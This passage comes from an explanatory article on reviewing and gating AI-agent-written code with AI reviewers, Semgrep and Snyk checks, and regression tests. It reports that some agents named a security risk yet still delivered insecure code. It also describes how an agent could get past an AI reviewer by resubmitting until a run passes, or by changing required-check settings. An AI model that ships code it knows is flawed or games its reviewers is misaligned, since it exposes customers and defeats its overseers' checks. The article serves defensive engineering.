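3. The coordinator removes duplicates, checks findings against the source code and drops false alarms.
4. It then decides whether to approve the change.

daily.dev reports that Cloudflare ran 131,246 of these reviews in 30 days, with a median time of 3 minutes and 39 seconds and a cost of $0.98 per review. At that price, a small company could review every change. But speed and cost don't indicate how many vulnerabilities a reviewer catches, and filtering out false alarms can also remove real findings. For the job page, a coordinator would have to recognise that "no ownership check" is a serious finding even though the page works as requested.

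A model that reviews code it wrote might overlook the same mistakes twice. Pedhapati and Jaiswal's internal comparison is only weak evidence of this. Claude had written vinext, and Claude Opus 4.6 "missed a lot" in review, while Gemini 2.5 Pro caught everything that the other models found. But GPT-5.2, which hadn't written the code, did worst of all. Gemini may simply have worked better with Hacktron's software, and the company published no scores.

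In the audit, Claude Code helped to check its own work, and the outside reviewers found no further flaws. This is some evidence against a large blind spot, but the reviewers could have missed the same flaws as the models.

A proper test would have several models write applications with known vulnerabilities and then have each model review all of them. If Claude found 60 percent of the flaws in its own code and 75 percent of those in GPT's, that wouldn't prove Claude is worse at reviewing its own code, because its flaws might be harder to find. The researchers would also need GPT's results on both sets. If GPT found 75 percent of Claude's flaws and 60 percent of its own, each model would be worse at reviewing its own work. Until somebody runs this test, having a second model review the code is a reasonable precaution, but a weak reviewer from another company may be worse than a strong one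 from the same company.

### Warnings and blocked merges

Finding a mistake protects customers only if somebody fixes it, and a warning doesn't ensure that. In the replayed tasks, some agents named a risk and still delivered the insecure code.

A blocking check prevents the change from becoming part of the project. The repair company could have its code-hosting service run these commands on every pull request:

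```yaml
- run: semgrep scan --config rules/ --error --disable-nosem
- run: npm test
```

Semgrep's `--error` option makes it report failure when a rule matches, and `--disable-nosem` makes it ignore comments that suppress an alert. But a failed check is only another warning unless the company marks the check as required. As with the ESLint rules, the agent must not be able to change that setting or approve its own exceptions.

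Whether a check should block code depends on its error rate. If a team had used Snyk to accept or reject o1's working applications, it would have rejected 16 because of false alarms and accepted 64 that the attacks could exploit. False alarms are worse in a blocking check than in a warning because work stops until somebody deals with them. A team that sees them every day may start approving exceptions without reading the alerts.

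An AI reviewer's verdict can also change from one run to the next. Suppose a reviewer detects a flaw in 70 percent of runs, and an agent can resubmit the same code until it passes. If the runs are independent, the chance that the code passes at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. The company could prevent this by keeping the rejection in place until the agent changes the relevant code or a person dismisses the finding.

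A better solution is to turn the finding into a test. If the reviewer reports that customer 2 can read customer 1's invoice, an agent can write a test that makes this request and checks for a 404 response. If the test fails, the finding is real, and the test blocks the change until the agent adds the ownership check. If it passes, either the finding was false or the test is wrong, so a person may still need to look. A correct test stays in the project and catches the mistake if a later change brings it back.

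vinext had blocking tests too, and its flaws got through because no test covered them. Each confirmed finding can close one of those gaps. For people who build alone with an agent, the check may also need to be somewhere else. If the agent publishes straight to the live site, there is no pull request to block, so the tests have to run as part of publishing and stop it when they fail.
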